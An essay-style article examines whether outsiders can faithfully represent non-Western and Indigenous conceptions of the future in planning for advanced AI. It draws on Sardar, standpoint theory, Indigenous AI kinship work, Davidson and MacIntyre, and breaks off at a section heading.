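# Whether outsiders can represent non-Western conceptions of the future, and how diverse values enter planning for AI

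## What the question is and how it arose in AI planning

Most long-range thinking about advanced artificial intelligence has been about disasters to avoid. A smaller body of work asks what a good outcome would look like, and much of it comes from a few intellectual circles in the United States and Britain. Members of those circles now often say that this work should include other traditions, which raises the question of whether they can represent those traditions themselves or whether only people who belong to them can. Anthropologists and philosophers have long argued over such questions, but AI planners have only recently encountered them.

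*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts existing proposals into five overlapping clusters. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to do most human intellectual work, and a post-AGI future is a world that such AI has reshaped. Under "abundance aligns incentives", AI makes the world so rich, and bargaining so easy, that people gain more from cooperation than from conflict. In a liberal pluralist future, groups live by their own ideas of the good and anyone may leave. In a waypoint future, humanity reaches a safe condition, which some call viatopia, and keeps thinking from there before making a final choice. In a cosmic bargain, humanity agrees to keep a limited share of the universe and leave the rest to its AI successors. Under preference extrapolation, AI works out what people would want on reflection and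 acts on it, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition.

The list of open questions near the end includes an admission that the visions "draw almost entirely from AI safety, EA, rationalist, and analytic philosophy discourse". AI safety is research on keeping AI from doing serious harm. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The rationalists are a largely online community devoted to better reasoning, and they overlap heavily with both groups. Analytic philosophy is the dominant style in philosophy departments in the English-speaking world. The same entry lists religious thought and non-Western philosophy as sources from which someone might still try to "come up with" positive visions, but it leaves open who that would be. Someone in Oxford who reads Confucius could try, and the difficulty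 is whether the result would be a Confucian vision.

The post also indirectly explains why the difficulty surfaced so late. Nearly every value system counts extinction and mass suffering as bad, so a planner who only wants to avoid them can make a lot of progress without asking whose values to use. But choosing a future to aim for requires value judgements on which people disagree. Planners have barely begun to make that choice. A workshop organiser wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there".

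### Who writes the visions

The forum post's admission covers only one writer's reading list, but other evidence suggests that the list is typical. Effective altruists cluster in a few places, with London and the San Francisco Bay Area the largest hubs in the *EA Survey 2024*. Company leaders reach a much bigger public than forum writers, and two researchers have reviewed the leaders' publications.

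In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) listed 19 people with direct power over AI's funding and development: chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading companies, partners in venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He chose 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven of the 19, and coded them sentence by sentence for trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Each text's score is the weighted count of passages for that view minus the weighted count against it. The typical text was moderately in favour, but scores varied very widely. Ten of the 14 claimed both that technology will bring a far better or even utopian world and that it is the main or inevitable driver of progress. *The Intelligence Age*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, includes a sentence about prosperity shared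 by everyone, in which Pérez-Urbina finds that AI has the power to act and humanity is a "passive beneficiary". The codes and weights are one analyst's, and they measure faith in technology, not cultural narrowness.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) looks more specifically at who benefits in visions of AI's future and who writes them. It examines the rhetorical moves shared by two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In both essays, the most prominent beneficiaries are people in the developing world who suffer from disease, poverty and authoritarian rule. Amodei projects that AI-enabled growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade. Barkett objects that these people had no part in saying what the technology should be for or which risks are acceptable. Two essays are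 a small sample, though, and Barkett makes no claim about how they were received by readers in Lagos or Dhaka, many of whom might welcome the higher income. Barkett cites earlier scholarship for the view that publics in the global South favour precaution, fair distribution and local control more than the essays do, but does not test it. Without such a test, the fact that these publics did not write the essays does not show that they would have written something different.

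The academic literature on AI catastrophe looks no broader. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two large citation databases for peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and kept 81, each read by at least two of them. They found few papers that drew on the social sciences or humanities. They also complain that the papers' speculation started from conditions that left out African and Chinese visions of AI. Some of this results from their decision to include only papers in English, which would have excluded a debate in Chinese. They are also open critics of the literature they reviewed.

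Including the industry's critics does not close the gap. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology developed without restraint; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which puts present harms first. For each manifesto, the paper examines the future it proposes, the social order it assumes, the place of technology and the room left for human choice. DAIR comes closest to an answer on authorship, since it wants marginalized communities to help make the futures they will live in. But the paper leaves geography and Indigenous knowledge to future research, roughly as the forum post did.

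Even in research on bias in AI, a neighbouring field, authorship is concentrated in the United States. *Whose fairness?* (2026) reports that the United States accounts for 55.4% of authorship in general work on fairness and China for 1.5%. China's share is 19.1% in fairness work on language models, so a shortage of Chinese researchers can't explain its low share of the general work. Country is a rough proxy for culture, though, since a scholar raised in Accra and employed in Boston would normally be counted as American.

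Planning for AI within a small circle is a problem even for people who care only about accuracy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, point out that AI forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. They propose bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems. A team could recruit all of these specialists in Boston, so the proposal would broaden the range of disciplines but not necessarily the range of cultures.

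African governments have published their own visions of AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) collects AI strategies and policy frameworks from the African Union and thirteen African countries, including Nigeria, Egypt and Rwanda, and codes them for features such as tone and how strongly they present AI as a driver of development. Some treat AI mainly as a source of growth and pay little attention to risk, and according to the study, the aspirations in such documents may exceed what a state can soon carry out. Any government might want growth and better public services, so a national strategy may be the wrong place to learn what people in Kano or Aksum think the future is and what they think they owe to it.

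### Foresight, scenarios and conceptions of the future

Foresight is organised work on possible and desirable futures, meant to inform present decisions. Governments and businesses increasingly want it, and scholars in both the global South and the global North supply it, according to *Futures Research* from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific change.

AI planners often use scenarios, which are detailed stories of possible futures. Unlike a forecast, which gives a date or a probability, a scenario describes a situation to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG invites policymakers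 to test their policies against all of them. While drafting, it sought feedback from other AI scenario projects and joined an informal study group of people doing the same work. Consulting peers is sensible, but it is also one way the group of people who write these scenarios stays small.

A group's conception of the future is what it believes about how time runs, what is to come, what people owe to the future and what would make it good. A scenario can be about a region without including any conception held there. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) sketches three futures for the global South. In the best, location stops mattering because everyone can get expert knowledge on demand. In the worst, an automated economy no longer needs most people's labour and leaves them out. In the one judged most likely, present inequalities deepen without any clear break. These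 scenarios deal seriously with access, income and power. But the good future for someone in a remote district is defined as having the same diagnosis, schooling and advice as a resident of the richest cities, and the paper does not consider whether people there picture a good life differently. A planner who added it to the forum's map would be adding a place but no new conception of the future.

People can differ in how they picture the future as well as in what they want it to be like. Two groups may disagree about what the year 2100 should be like while both imagine themselves walking towards it. In Aymara, a language of the Andean highlands, *nayra* means eye and front but is also used for the past, while *qhipa*, back, is used for the future. The past is therefore in front, where it can be seen, and the future is behind. An organiser who asks a group to look ahead and choose a destination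 assumes a picture of the future that the group might not share. It is unclear how much this matters for planning, since the way people talk about time does not determine how they plan.

### Describing, extrapolating and speaking for

Calls to include other traditions usually fail to distinguish three tasks. The first is to describe a conception of the future, which means reporting accurately what the people who hold it think. The second is to extrapolate it by working out what the tradition implies about a situation that its texts and practices never addressed, as is nearly always the case with advanced AI. The third is to speak for the people who hold it, presenting a view as theirs in a setting where it will be treated as theirs, such as a government consultation.

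Suppose a foreign linguist who has spent years on Aymara describes the usage above correctly, and Aymara speakers who read the account agree with it. A company then asks the linguist what farmers in the region would want from an AI that predicts the weather. The linguist reasons that people who place the future out of sight behind them will distrust prediction, and advises against the product. This inference is plausible but probably wrong, even though the description it rests on is correct. Andean farmers have long judged the coming rains by how bright the Pleiades look in June, and might be very glad of a better instrument.

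Suppose instead that the linguist guesses right, and a ministry records the advice in its minutes as the Aymara position. The linguist still had no standing to give it in the community's name, because no Aymara community chose the linguist or can dismiss them.

People can also skip the first job and go straight to the others. Altman and Amodei both address humanity at large. In the passages that Barkett quotes, Amodei argues that simple moral intuitions, followed to their conclusion, tend to lead to democracy, the rule of law and Enlightenment values. One can extrapolate like this on behalf of everyone alive without describing any particular tradition.

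The separation matters because each job requires different evidence. A description can be checked against texts and with living members. An extrapolation is much harder to check because no text covers the case, and the members may disagree or never have thought about it. Authority to speak for a community comes from its consent or its institutions, not from accuracy. An elected leader may have that authority while knowing less of the old teaching than a visiting scholar.

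Much then depends on who counts as an insider, meaning someone shaped by the tradition and accountable to it. People can meet both conditions to different degrees. A woman who grew up in Buenos Aires as the granddaughter of Aymara migrants may meet them less fully than her cousins in the highlands, and the linguist who has spent thirty years in the village and married there may meet them in part.

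"Non-Western" is an even looser term. Confucian scholars, Yoruba diviners, Shia jurists and Māori elders have little in common except that they are not European. Māori live in a country that most people would call Western, most Christians now live outside Europe and North America, and writers disagree about where to put Latin America. Lechuga López and Lara see the same problem with "global South", which they call a "morally sanitized label" and use only as shorthand for regions at a structural disadvantage in the world economy. They add that the label hides important divisions, because elites in those regions may benefit from AI while their poorer neighbours are overlooked. "Non-Western" is likewise best read as shorthand for traditions outside both Europe and the societies its settlers founded, though some would drop the word altogether. People also use it for the traditions of Indigenous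 peoples within those societies, meaning peoples who descend from those who lived in a land before colonisation or state rule and who identify as distinct.

Three positions on whether an outsider can do this work underlie the disagreement about words. The first is that only people who are shaped by a tradition and accountable to it can say what its future is, and that outsiders who try will end up describing their own. The second is that an outsider who learns the language, texts and practices well enough can describe a tradition faithfully and work out what its members would want from AI. The third is that the line between insiders and outsiders is misdrawn, because traditions borrow from one another, contain disagreements and change, and most people belong to more than one.

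## The view that a people's future can be told only from within

The argument for leaving a people's future to its own members is older than planning for advanced AI. In *Colonising the future*, the British-Pakistani scholar Ziauddin Sardar (1993) used an early version of this argument to criticize futures studies, the academic field that developed around forecasting and foresight after the Second World War. He examined who was included in the field's reading guides for newcomers.

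*Future Survey*, the main abstracting journal, covered only publications in English, and its editor acknowledged that Americans had written most of them. The four bibliographies in the first issue of a UNESCO guide for readers worldwide contained only one entry by a non-Western writer. A standard introduction by the president of the World Future Society ended with a reading list of 119 items, none by a non-Western writer. For *What Futurists Believe*, its two authors showed ten business subscribers a list of 125 futurists and then profiled 17, all of them white men and nearly all American. They explained that US futurists knew less about the non-Western ones. In Sardar's account, such omissions perpetuate themselves because scholars cite the people they can find, teachers assign the people scholars cite, and students take the result to be the whole field.

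Sardar chose these works by hand, but they were important reference works and the counts are stark. The counts show who was missing, though not what those people would have said, or that an American could not have said it for them. The same limits apply to the two chief executives' essays that Barkett examined.

Sardar's complaint about futurists who did draw on other cultures comes closer to showing that. He describes two bad habits. One, the "Columbus affliction", is treating the rest of the world as territory or a market. The other, the "More syndrome", is named after Thomas More, who used reports of the New World to write about Europe's troubles in *Utopia*. Sardar's main example of the second habit is the physicist Fritjof Capra, who held that Indian mystics had given the best descriptions of the subatomic world and that systems theory comes close to Eastern views of nature. Sardar relays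 the Indian writer Claude Alvares's reply that systems theory is still the work of an analysing mind, which mystics rank below intuition, and that if physics changes, the Indian ideas Capra tied to it will look outdated.

Capra's case shows that someone can admire a tradition, quote it at length and still reshape it to suit the needs of another tradition. It is weaker evidence that outsiders inevitably do so. Critics from India can also oversimplify Indian thought. Alvares, for example, generalizes about how "non-Western cultures" regard the mind, yet one of the thinkers at issue, the Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna, is famous for close logical argument.

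Sardar ended by warning that orientalism had colonised the history of non-Western peoples, anthropology their cultures and development their present, and that futures studies was about to colonise their future. Scholars still start from this charge. Ali and de Falco (2026), in *Dialogues on Decoloniality Through Critical Future Studies*, cite it as background to interviews with twelve academics who study how colonial hierarchies outlast colonial rule. Although the interviewees were recruited through one another's networks, Ali and de Falco describe the futures these academics imagined as contested.

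### The argument about knowledge

Sardar's charge is mostly about power, and it could be true even if outsiders were good at describing and extending other traditions. The claim that they cannot be good at it needs an argument about knowledge, which goes roughly like this:

1. A concept gets its meaning from the language and practices in which people use it.
2. To extend a tradition to something new, someone has to judge which parts of it are central and which can give way.
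3. People learn that judgement by taking part in the tradition and being corrected by others who already have it.
4. Outsiders who lack the judgement fill the gaps with assumptions from home, usually without noticing.

Even if the argument is right, an outsider can describe a people accurately by asking them what they think and watching what they do. The argument is a challenge to extrapolation, because the people concerned may not have said or done anything yet.

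Its opening claim owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who also pointed out that a list of a word's past uses never determines the next use by itself. *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay on AI by four Indigenous artists and scholars, Lewis, Arista and colleagues, contains good illustrations. Plains Cree divides everything into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate, but a record, a radio and a television set are not, and certain toys become animate while a child plays with them. Someone who had learned from a grammar book that "animate" means roughly "alive" would get the record player and the toys wrong, and would not know how to classify a chatbot. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, spent two years explaining *aloha* to a Facebook group, one word a day. Definitions did not convey enough, so Arista added songs, chants and hula, and asked readers to correct mistakes.

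A telephone call between two Cree speakers illustrates this judgement about what is central. Archer Pechawis, an artist, asked the knowledge keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people would accept AIs into their circle of kinship. Goulet went straight to how they would address them, using *nisîmis* for an AI that is a younger brother or sister and *nimis* for one that is an older sister. An outsider would probably have started with whether machines have feelings, rather than with how they would be related to people.

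Some traditions themselves teach that this kind of judgement comes only from taking part. In the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite writes about sweat lodges, covered willow frames where people pray and purify themselves in the steam from heated stones. In Kite's account, a person who wants to build a lodge properly starts by keeping the fire for someone else's lodge, then assists others until a vision calls them to begin their own practice.

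The manifesto that Lewis and colleagues were answering is an example of assumptions brought from home. In it, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued against the belief that computers can capture the whole world. He wrote that everything is connected, as many Indigenous thinkers had long said, but then praised design guidelines that made human well-being the purpose of AI. He still assumed that humans come first, although he wrote the manifesto to escape that sort of thinking.

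These cases make the argument plausible, but they are too few to establish the "usually" in "usually without noticing."

### Standpoint theory and hermeneutical injustice

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from Marxist ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, supports the claim that people's place in society affects what they notice. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes a social location from a standpoint. A social location is a person's position in a hierarchy of power, which shapes what they learn from daily life. A standpoint is a critical understanding, gained through effort, of how that hierarchy affects knowledge. People lower in the hierarchy may know things that those above them do not know or would rather not know.

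Pechawis's worries about AI fit this well. Pechawis fears powerful AIs that obey governments and companies and act on the same values that fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples, not the machines escaping human control that much AI safety research is about. Someone whose people have been harmed by well-run institutions has reason to think of this danger early. But many non-Indigenous writers share the fear, so people from other backgrounds can evidently reach it too.

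Standpoint theory does not by itself imply that only insiders can tell a people's future. Wylie rejects the ideas that all members of a group share some essence and that oppression automatically makes people right. Theorists disagree about whether someone must belong to a group to achieve its standpoint, and Tilton (2022) surveys the dispute in *That's Above My Paygrade*. Patricia Hill Collins, a sociologist, describes the standpoint of Black women in the United States as unavailable to others. Sandra Harding, one of the theory's best-known defenders, denied in 1991 that membership was necessary. Tilton agrees with Harding and thinks the stricter view does political harm because it gives privileged people an excuse to stay ignorant and silent.

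Standpoint theory is also poorly suited to the use that defenders of insiders want to make of it, because it is about power, and a tradition's best-informed members are often its most powerful ones. Under the theory, a tenant farmer would be better placed than the village elder to explain how the village works, but a Confucian professor in Beijing would have no special advantage.

The concept of hermeneutical injustice, from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), helps to explain why outsiders may not notice what they are missing. People suffer this injustice when their society lacks the concepts to make sense of an important part of their experience, because people like them have had little say in forming those concepts. Fricker's central example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor kept molesting her. When she claimed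 unemployment benefit, she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving, and the claim failed. The phrase "sexual harassment" came into use when Wood and other women met to compare experiences.

Something similar could happen when an AI company surveys a community about privacy, bias and jobs. A person who believes that the company owes something to the river that cools its servers has no box to tick, so the company will conclude that nobody minds about the river. The working group makes a related complaint about declarations on AI ethics, which put supposedly universal values first and treat cultural values as an extra. In the survey example, only the company lacks the relevant concept, whereas in Wood's case she and her employer both lacked it. Gaile Pohlhaus, another philosopher, has argued that powerful people sometimes refuse to learn concepts that others have already worked out.

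Wood's story also shows that such gaps can close. In 1986 the US Supreme Court, which then had one woman among its nine members, accepted sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination. The judges could grasp the concept without having been harassed themselves, but they needed someone who had been harassed to supply it. Hermeneutical injustice is therefore a better argument for letting insiders speak first than for excluding outsiders.

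### Extending kinship to machines

The 2018 essay led to one of the most developed attempts by people within a tradition to extend it to AI. Its authors and others organised two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019, which produced the position paper. Thirty-five people from Hawaiian, Māori, Cree, Lakota, Cherokee, Basque and other communities accepted invitations. They asked what, from an Indigenous perspective, their relationship with AI should be.

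The reasoning starts from a belief, common to many of these traditions, that kinship extends beyond humans to animals, plants, stones and wind. Kin have duties to each other. Communities also have protocols, or proper ways of starting and maintaining a relationship, which they can use to bring in a newcomer. So a developer should ask what relationship is being built and what each side will owe before asking what an AI is for.

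Arista reaches this conclusion through the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose buried body grew the first *kalo*, or taro, the main food of Hawaiians. A second child, named after the first, looked after the plant, and it has fed their descendants ever since. Food is therefore a relative who must be cared for, and Arista proposes treating AI the same way, as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. Arista writes that AI currently adds to the power and standing of its developers alone, which upsets *pono*, or right balance.

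Kite argues differently, drawing on Lakota thought. In this account, humans cannot create spirits, which come from elsewhere, so it makes little sense to ask whether engineers have given a machine a soul. But stones are ancestors that can speak and help, and computers are made from mined materials, so anyone who enters a relationship with an AI has already entered one with the mine.

Kite turns this into a procedure for building a computer, modelled stage by stage on the sweat lodge. The builders first study with knowledge keepers who understand computing, ethics and mining. They establish that the community needs the machine and list everyone it affects, including the raw materials. They give something back for what they take, such as fair wages and land restored to health. When the computer is ready, they name it and announce it to those affected, and they remain responsible for its repair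 and reuse. Kite admits that some of this is not yet possible.

The working group's seven guidelines are more general. Developers should work with particular communities, answer to them first and leave them in control of their data. They should consider the whole life of a system, from extracting its materials to returning them to the earth. Each community decides what place an AI may have among its relations. One team at the second workshop also began an app, Hua Kiʻi, that recognises objects in pictures and gives their Hawaiian names. The team had to use software built on non-Indigenous models of language, and digital dictionaries that were often flawed products of colonial history.

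Kinship can also shape how a program computes. In *Out of the Black Box*, Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) report encouraging results from using an Aboriginal kinship system as the framework for selection in genetic computing, in which a program breeds and selects candidate solutions over many generations. This differs greatly from calling an AI a younger sibling, although both extend the institution of kinship.

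Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, apply the argument to the idea of intelligence. They quote a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Under this definition, intelligence is a property that a single agent has to some degree. Lewis and colleagues want to treat it as something that exists in relationships among people, and between people and the places and creatures around them. On their view, whether an action is intelligent depends on a community and its land.

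Their Indigenous-led research programme tries to build systems on this basis. Members start by listening to a community and imagining with it what it might want. They then put some of its knowledge into a form a computer can process, build a prototype, and let knowledge holders test and correct it before anyone uses it. A group in Hawaiʻi is working on software to advise farmers. Lewis and colleagues say existing tools of this kind are designed to extract as much as possible from the land, whereas theirs should support a two-way relationship between people and soil.

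It is hard to tell how much these designs owe to the traditions. Many people who have never heard of Hāloa support repairable computers, fair wages in mines and healthy soil, and Kite cites an American repair campaign. The traditions may agree with the campaigners. But most of the workshop participants did work that combined Indigenous culture and digital technology, many of them in universities, and they may have brought the assumptions of those circles with them, as outsiders do. The better evidence of the traditions' influence is the requirements that an environmental engineer would be least likely to propose, such as counting the ore among those with a stake in the machine.

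Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the programme could fail because the gap between Indigenous knowledge and computing might be too wide to bridge. They write that the programme is worth trying partly to find out whether the gap can be bridged. So insiders can doubt whether their knowledge will survive translation into code, even when they translate it themselves.

### Indigenous futurisms

Fiction is another way to extend a tradition. Grace Dillon, an Anishinaabe scholar of literature, coined the term Indigenous futurisms for science fiction and related art in which Indigenous people imagine their own futures, and collected examples in the anthology *Walking the Clouds* (2012). She uses the Anishinaabe word *biskaabiiyang*, roughly "returning to ourselves", for what many of these works do. They go back to ancestral teachings, work out what colonisation has done to them, and carry them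 into the future.

The plots often depart from those of Western science fiction. Many of the writers treat the epidemics, wars and land seizures that followed the arrival of Europeans as the end of the world, and their characters live long afterwards. AI scenarios tend to place the catastrophe in the future, when humanity as a whole could lose control of its future for the first time. A reader whose great-grandparents lost control of theirs may find it odd to describe that loss as humanity's first.

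Several contributors to the position paper took this approach. The Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan wrote a piece in the form of an Anishinaabe sacred story, in which an AI comes to humans as a gift from "the great mystery" through a contest between a boy and an elder being. This form places the AI's origin among the older stories about how things came to be.

A workshop in the Philippines did much the same with folklore. In *Invoking Indigeneity to Reimagine the Knowledge and Practice of Anticipation*, Cruz and Kahn-Parreño retell the story its participants made up about a sick princess who needs the fruit of a certain tree to recover. Shaman-scientists arrive with robots, drones and AI to copy the fruit, while the villagers chant and pray. The tree bears fruit before the scientists finish, but they carry on and later make a medicine from it.

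A story has to specify details that a list of principles can leave out, such as who gets the machine and whether the prayer works. It also isn't presented as a community's official position. That makes it safer to write but gives planners less information, since they can't tell from one story how many people would want to live in the future it describes.

### Whether insiders know better

AI is as new to the Cree as to everyone else, so they too have to extrapolate from their tradition. In early 2018 Pechawis held a dinner for friends, most of them Native and from several nations, and raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. Most of the guests opposed it, some vehemently. One later wrote that there was reason for caution because AI had so far advanced as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Goulet said yes, but "with a proviso". He said most people would treat a baby giraffe differently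 from his baby grandchild, and suggested that many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept AIs as kin. Pechawis later wrote that in Cree understanding the machines are kin. An outsider who read the essay and reported that Indigenous people see AI as family would be wrong about most of the dinner guests.

Defenders of the insider view can reply that they never promised agreement. Pechawis and the guests disagreed about whether the reach of kinship matters more than AI's origins in exploitation. Defenders hold that members must make this kind of judgement themselves, and members do so by arguing with people they will have to go on living with. Sardar came to a similar position. According to Kulinich, a scholar at Seoul National University, Sardar argues in his later work that recovering old traditions is not enough and that people need the imagination to "think traditions forward".

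This is a good reason to leave the decision to members. But it is no longer a claim that they know the answer in advance, since there may be no answer until they have finished arguing. The working group seems to accept this. Its members write that they do not speak for their own communities, let alone for Indigenous peoples in general, and they expect those communities to challenge the paper. (When anyone may speak for others is a separate question, which the philosopher Linda Alcoff has made her own, as is a community's right to keep its knowledge to itself.)

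"Insider" also applies to fewer people than it may seem to. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, wrote a story for the position paper about a Hawaiʻi that has regained its independence and makes every visitor use an AI guide. Most public places there penalise the use of languages other than Hawaiian, and social credit scores steer people towards respectful behaviour. A planner who had read only about balance and reciprocity probably wouldn't have predicted those rules. But Running Wolf isn't Hawaiian, so on a strict reading his story is an outsider's account of Hawaiʻi's future.

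A more serious worry is that nothing could count against the view. If members reject an outsider's account, their rejection confirms the view. If they accept the account, a defender can say that the outsider had really become an insider, or that the members were being polite. If insiders reject another insider, the defender can say that this person has lost touch with the tradition.

Researchers can avoid this problem by saying beforehand who counts as an insider and what would count as success. They could ask insiders and well-prepared outsiders to work out what a tradition implies about some new AI product, remove the names, and have other members judge the results. If insiders have a judgement that outsiders lack, the judges should clearly prefer their answers, and by the widest margin in cases far from anything the tradition has dealt with before. Wylie's version of standpoint theory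 suits this approach because it holds that a standpoint's advantage has to be established for each project. Some defenders would object that separating a written answer from its author removes the relationships that give the knowledge its meaning. They may be right, but a planning team works largely from written answers, so an advantage that never shows up in them would be of little use to it.

Even without such a test, the position paper and the essay before it give some evidence against the strictest form of the view. Kite cites the anthropologist David Posthumus to explain the Lakota word *wakȟáŋ*, usually translated as "sacred". Kite also describes the ceremony of making relatives by quoting James Walker, a white doctor who recorded the accounts of Oglala holy men on the Pine Ridge reservation around 1900. Kite, a Lakota artist, evidently found both writers' descriptions good enough to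 build on, alongside the teachings of Kite's own family, though it was Kite who extended the ideas to AI.

Not all the insiders grew up in their culture, either. Jason Edward Lewis, who edited the position paper and co-wrote both of the other works on kinship and intelligence, was adopted out of a Hawaiian family as an infant and began returning to the culture in 2014. Pechawis calls his own grasp of Cree understanding imperfect, and relied heavily on Goulet. If people can acquire the judgement as adults, by working with those who have it and accepting correction, then taking part in the culture matters more than being born into it. Descent may give people access that others are denied, but the argument about knowledge does not show that people without that descent could not learn the same way.

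## The view that outsiders can learn and extend another tradition

Those who think outsiders can represent another tradition must defend two claims, that outsiders can describe the tradition and that they can extend it. In the early 1970s an American philosopher, an anthropologist and a sociologist each defended the first claim by arguing against the idea that a group's thinking is closed to everyone else. The second claim has fewer defenders, and the most useful is Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher better known for stressing how far traditions differ.

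### Whether a tradition could be untranslatable

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a conceptual scheme makes no sense. Some philosophers and linguists have held that each culture has its own such scheme, a system of categories that organises its members' experience, and that two schemes can differ so much that nobody can translate between them. If they were right, a planner in Oxford might be unable even to state what a Confucian hopes for.

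Suppose that explorers meet people whose sounds cannot be translated at all. To know that the sounds are a language, the explorers need some reason to think that the speakers have beliefs and intentions. But they could hardly attribute a belief as specific as Davidson's example, "perseverance keeps honor bright", to anyone without translating any sentences. Any evidence that the sounds were untranslatable would therefore also be a reason to doubt that they were speech.

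Davidson rejected a possible relativist reply, that something counts as a language if it organises the world, whether or not anyone can translate it. He argued that people can only organise things that have parts. They can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it is unclear what arranging the closet itself would mean. Two languages that organise the same things already share enough for translation to begin. He also pointed out that Benjamin Lee Whorf, the linguist who thought Hopi and English were too different to be matched, used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

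More often, translation fails only in places. In another of Davidson's examples, two friends watch a ketch sail by and one admires the handsome "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast is, but if the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that the two friends use the word differently. The listener has to work out what the speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time, and can only start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson called this assumption charity and wrote that it is "forced on us", because without a background of agreement nobody could tell a disagreement from a misunderstanding.

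Davidson's argument is a strong one against the claim that outsiders cannot, even in principle, understand a people's idea of the future. It does not show that any particular outsider has understood that idea. Davidson accepted that a language may have words with no counterpart in another, and he did not conclude that all humanity shares one conceptual scheme.

Charity also works best when both people can see what they are talking about, such as a boat, but nobody can point to what the living owe their grandchildren. An interpreter who assumes that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards may read those standards into their words. Capra was charitable in this sense when he praised Indian mystics for their grasp of physics. Davidson's method offers some protection against this, since a good interpretation has to make sense of nearly everything people say, including the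 passages that don't suit the interpreter. But few foresight teams will have enough material or time to do this.

### Learning a second first language

MacIntyre thought that Davidson's attack missed the kind of difference that makes traditions hard to translate. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes one of his examples, a person in Ireland around 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English planters. One town is called Doire Colmcille in Irish, meaning St Columba's oak grove, and people who use that name treat it as the same place it has been since 546. In English it is called Londonderry, after the London companies that settled it in the seventeenth century. A dictionary could pair the two names because they refer to the same town, but it would leave out that anyone who used either name also took a position on whose town it was.

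MacIntyre's remedy, in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), is to acquire what he called a second first language. *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (Cooper, 2015) explains how this differs from an ordinary second language. A traveller can use a phrasebook to get a taxi to a hotel, because the traveller's own purpose settles what matters in the conversation. To follow a joke or a poem, the same person might need to know almost anything about how the community lives. MacIntyre thought that an adult could learn this by living among the speakers and learning their language as a child does, without matching new sentences to ones in a language already known. The sign of success is "knowing how to go on and go further", which means being able to move from one use of an expression to a very different one, and perhaps then invent a third.

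Defenders of the insider view deny that outsiders can have this ability. MacIntyre could accept most of their argument about knowledge, including the claim that people learn the judgement by taking part, and still hold that newcomers can learn it. An outsider who had acquired Cree as a second first language could propose an answer to whether a chatbot is animate, and other speakers would take it seriously. Cooper adds that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of competence, so an outsider may speak fluently about farming and still need the phrasebook for religion.

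In a passage that The Fortnightly Review quotes from one of his later books, MacIntyre argues that only "a native speaker of two first languages" can recognise where translation between them breaks down. Most members of a tradition can't do this. For example, neither a villager who speaks only Aymara nor an AI company can tell which local ideas the company's English questionnaire has left out.

MacIntyre's model is Thomas Aquinas, who in the thirteenth century brought together the philosophies of Aristotle and Augustine by finding ways to say in each what people could previously say only in the other. Aquinas knew little Greek and read Aristotle in Latin translation, so "language" here means a way of reasoning more than a grammar and vocabulary. A planner who extends Confucian or Yoruba thought to AI is working on a living tradition, whose members can object, as no ancient Athenian could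 object to Aquinas.

MacIntyre does distinguish a fluent outsider from a member. In an extract published by Mars Hill Audio, he writes that an adherent of a tradition is always enacting "some further stage" in its development, whereas someone who understands another tradition tries to give the account that an adherent would give. On this reading, an outsider who extrapolates a tradition is predicting what its adherents will say, while the adherents' own extrapolations help determine what it becomes. If the adherents are still arguing, as the guests at Pechawis's dinner were, there is no settled view yet to check the prediction against. An outsider who wants to do more than predict can join the tradition, but a convert who answers to other members is no longer much of an outsider. MacIntyre himself, a former Marxist, became a Catholic in his fifties.

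### Understanding people without becoming one of them

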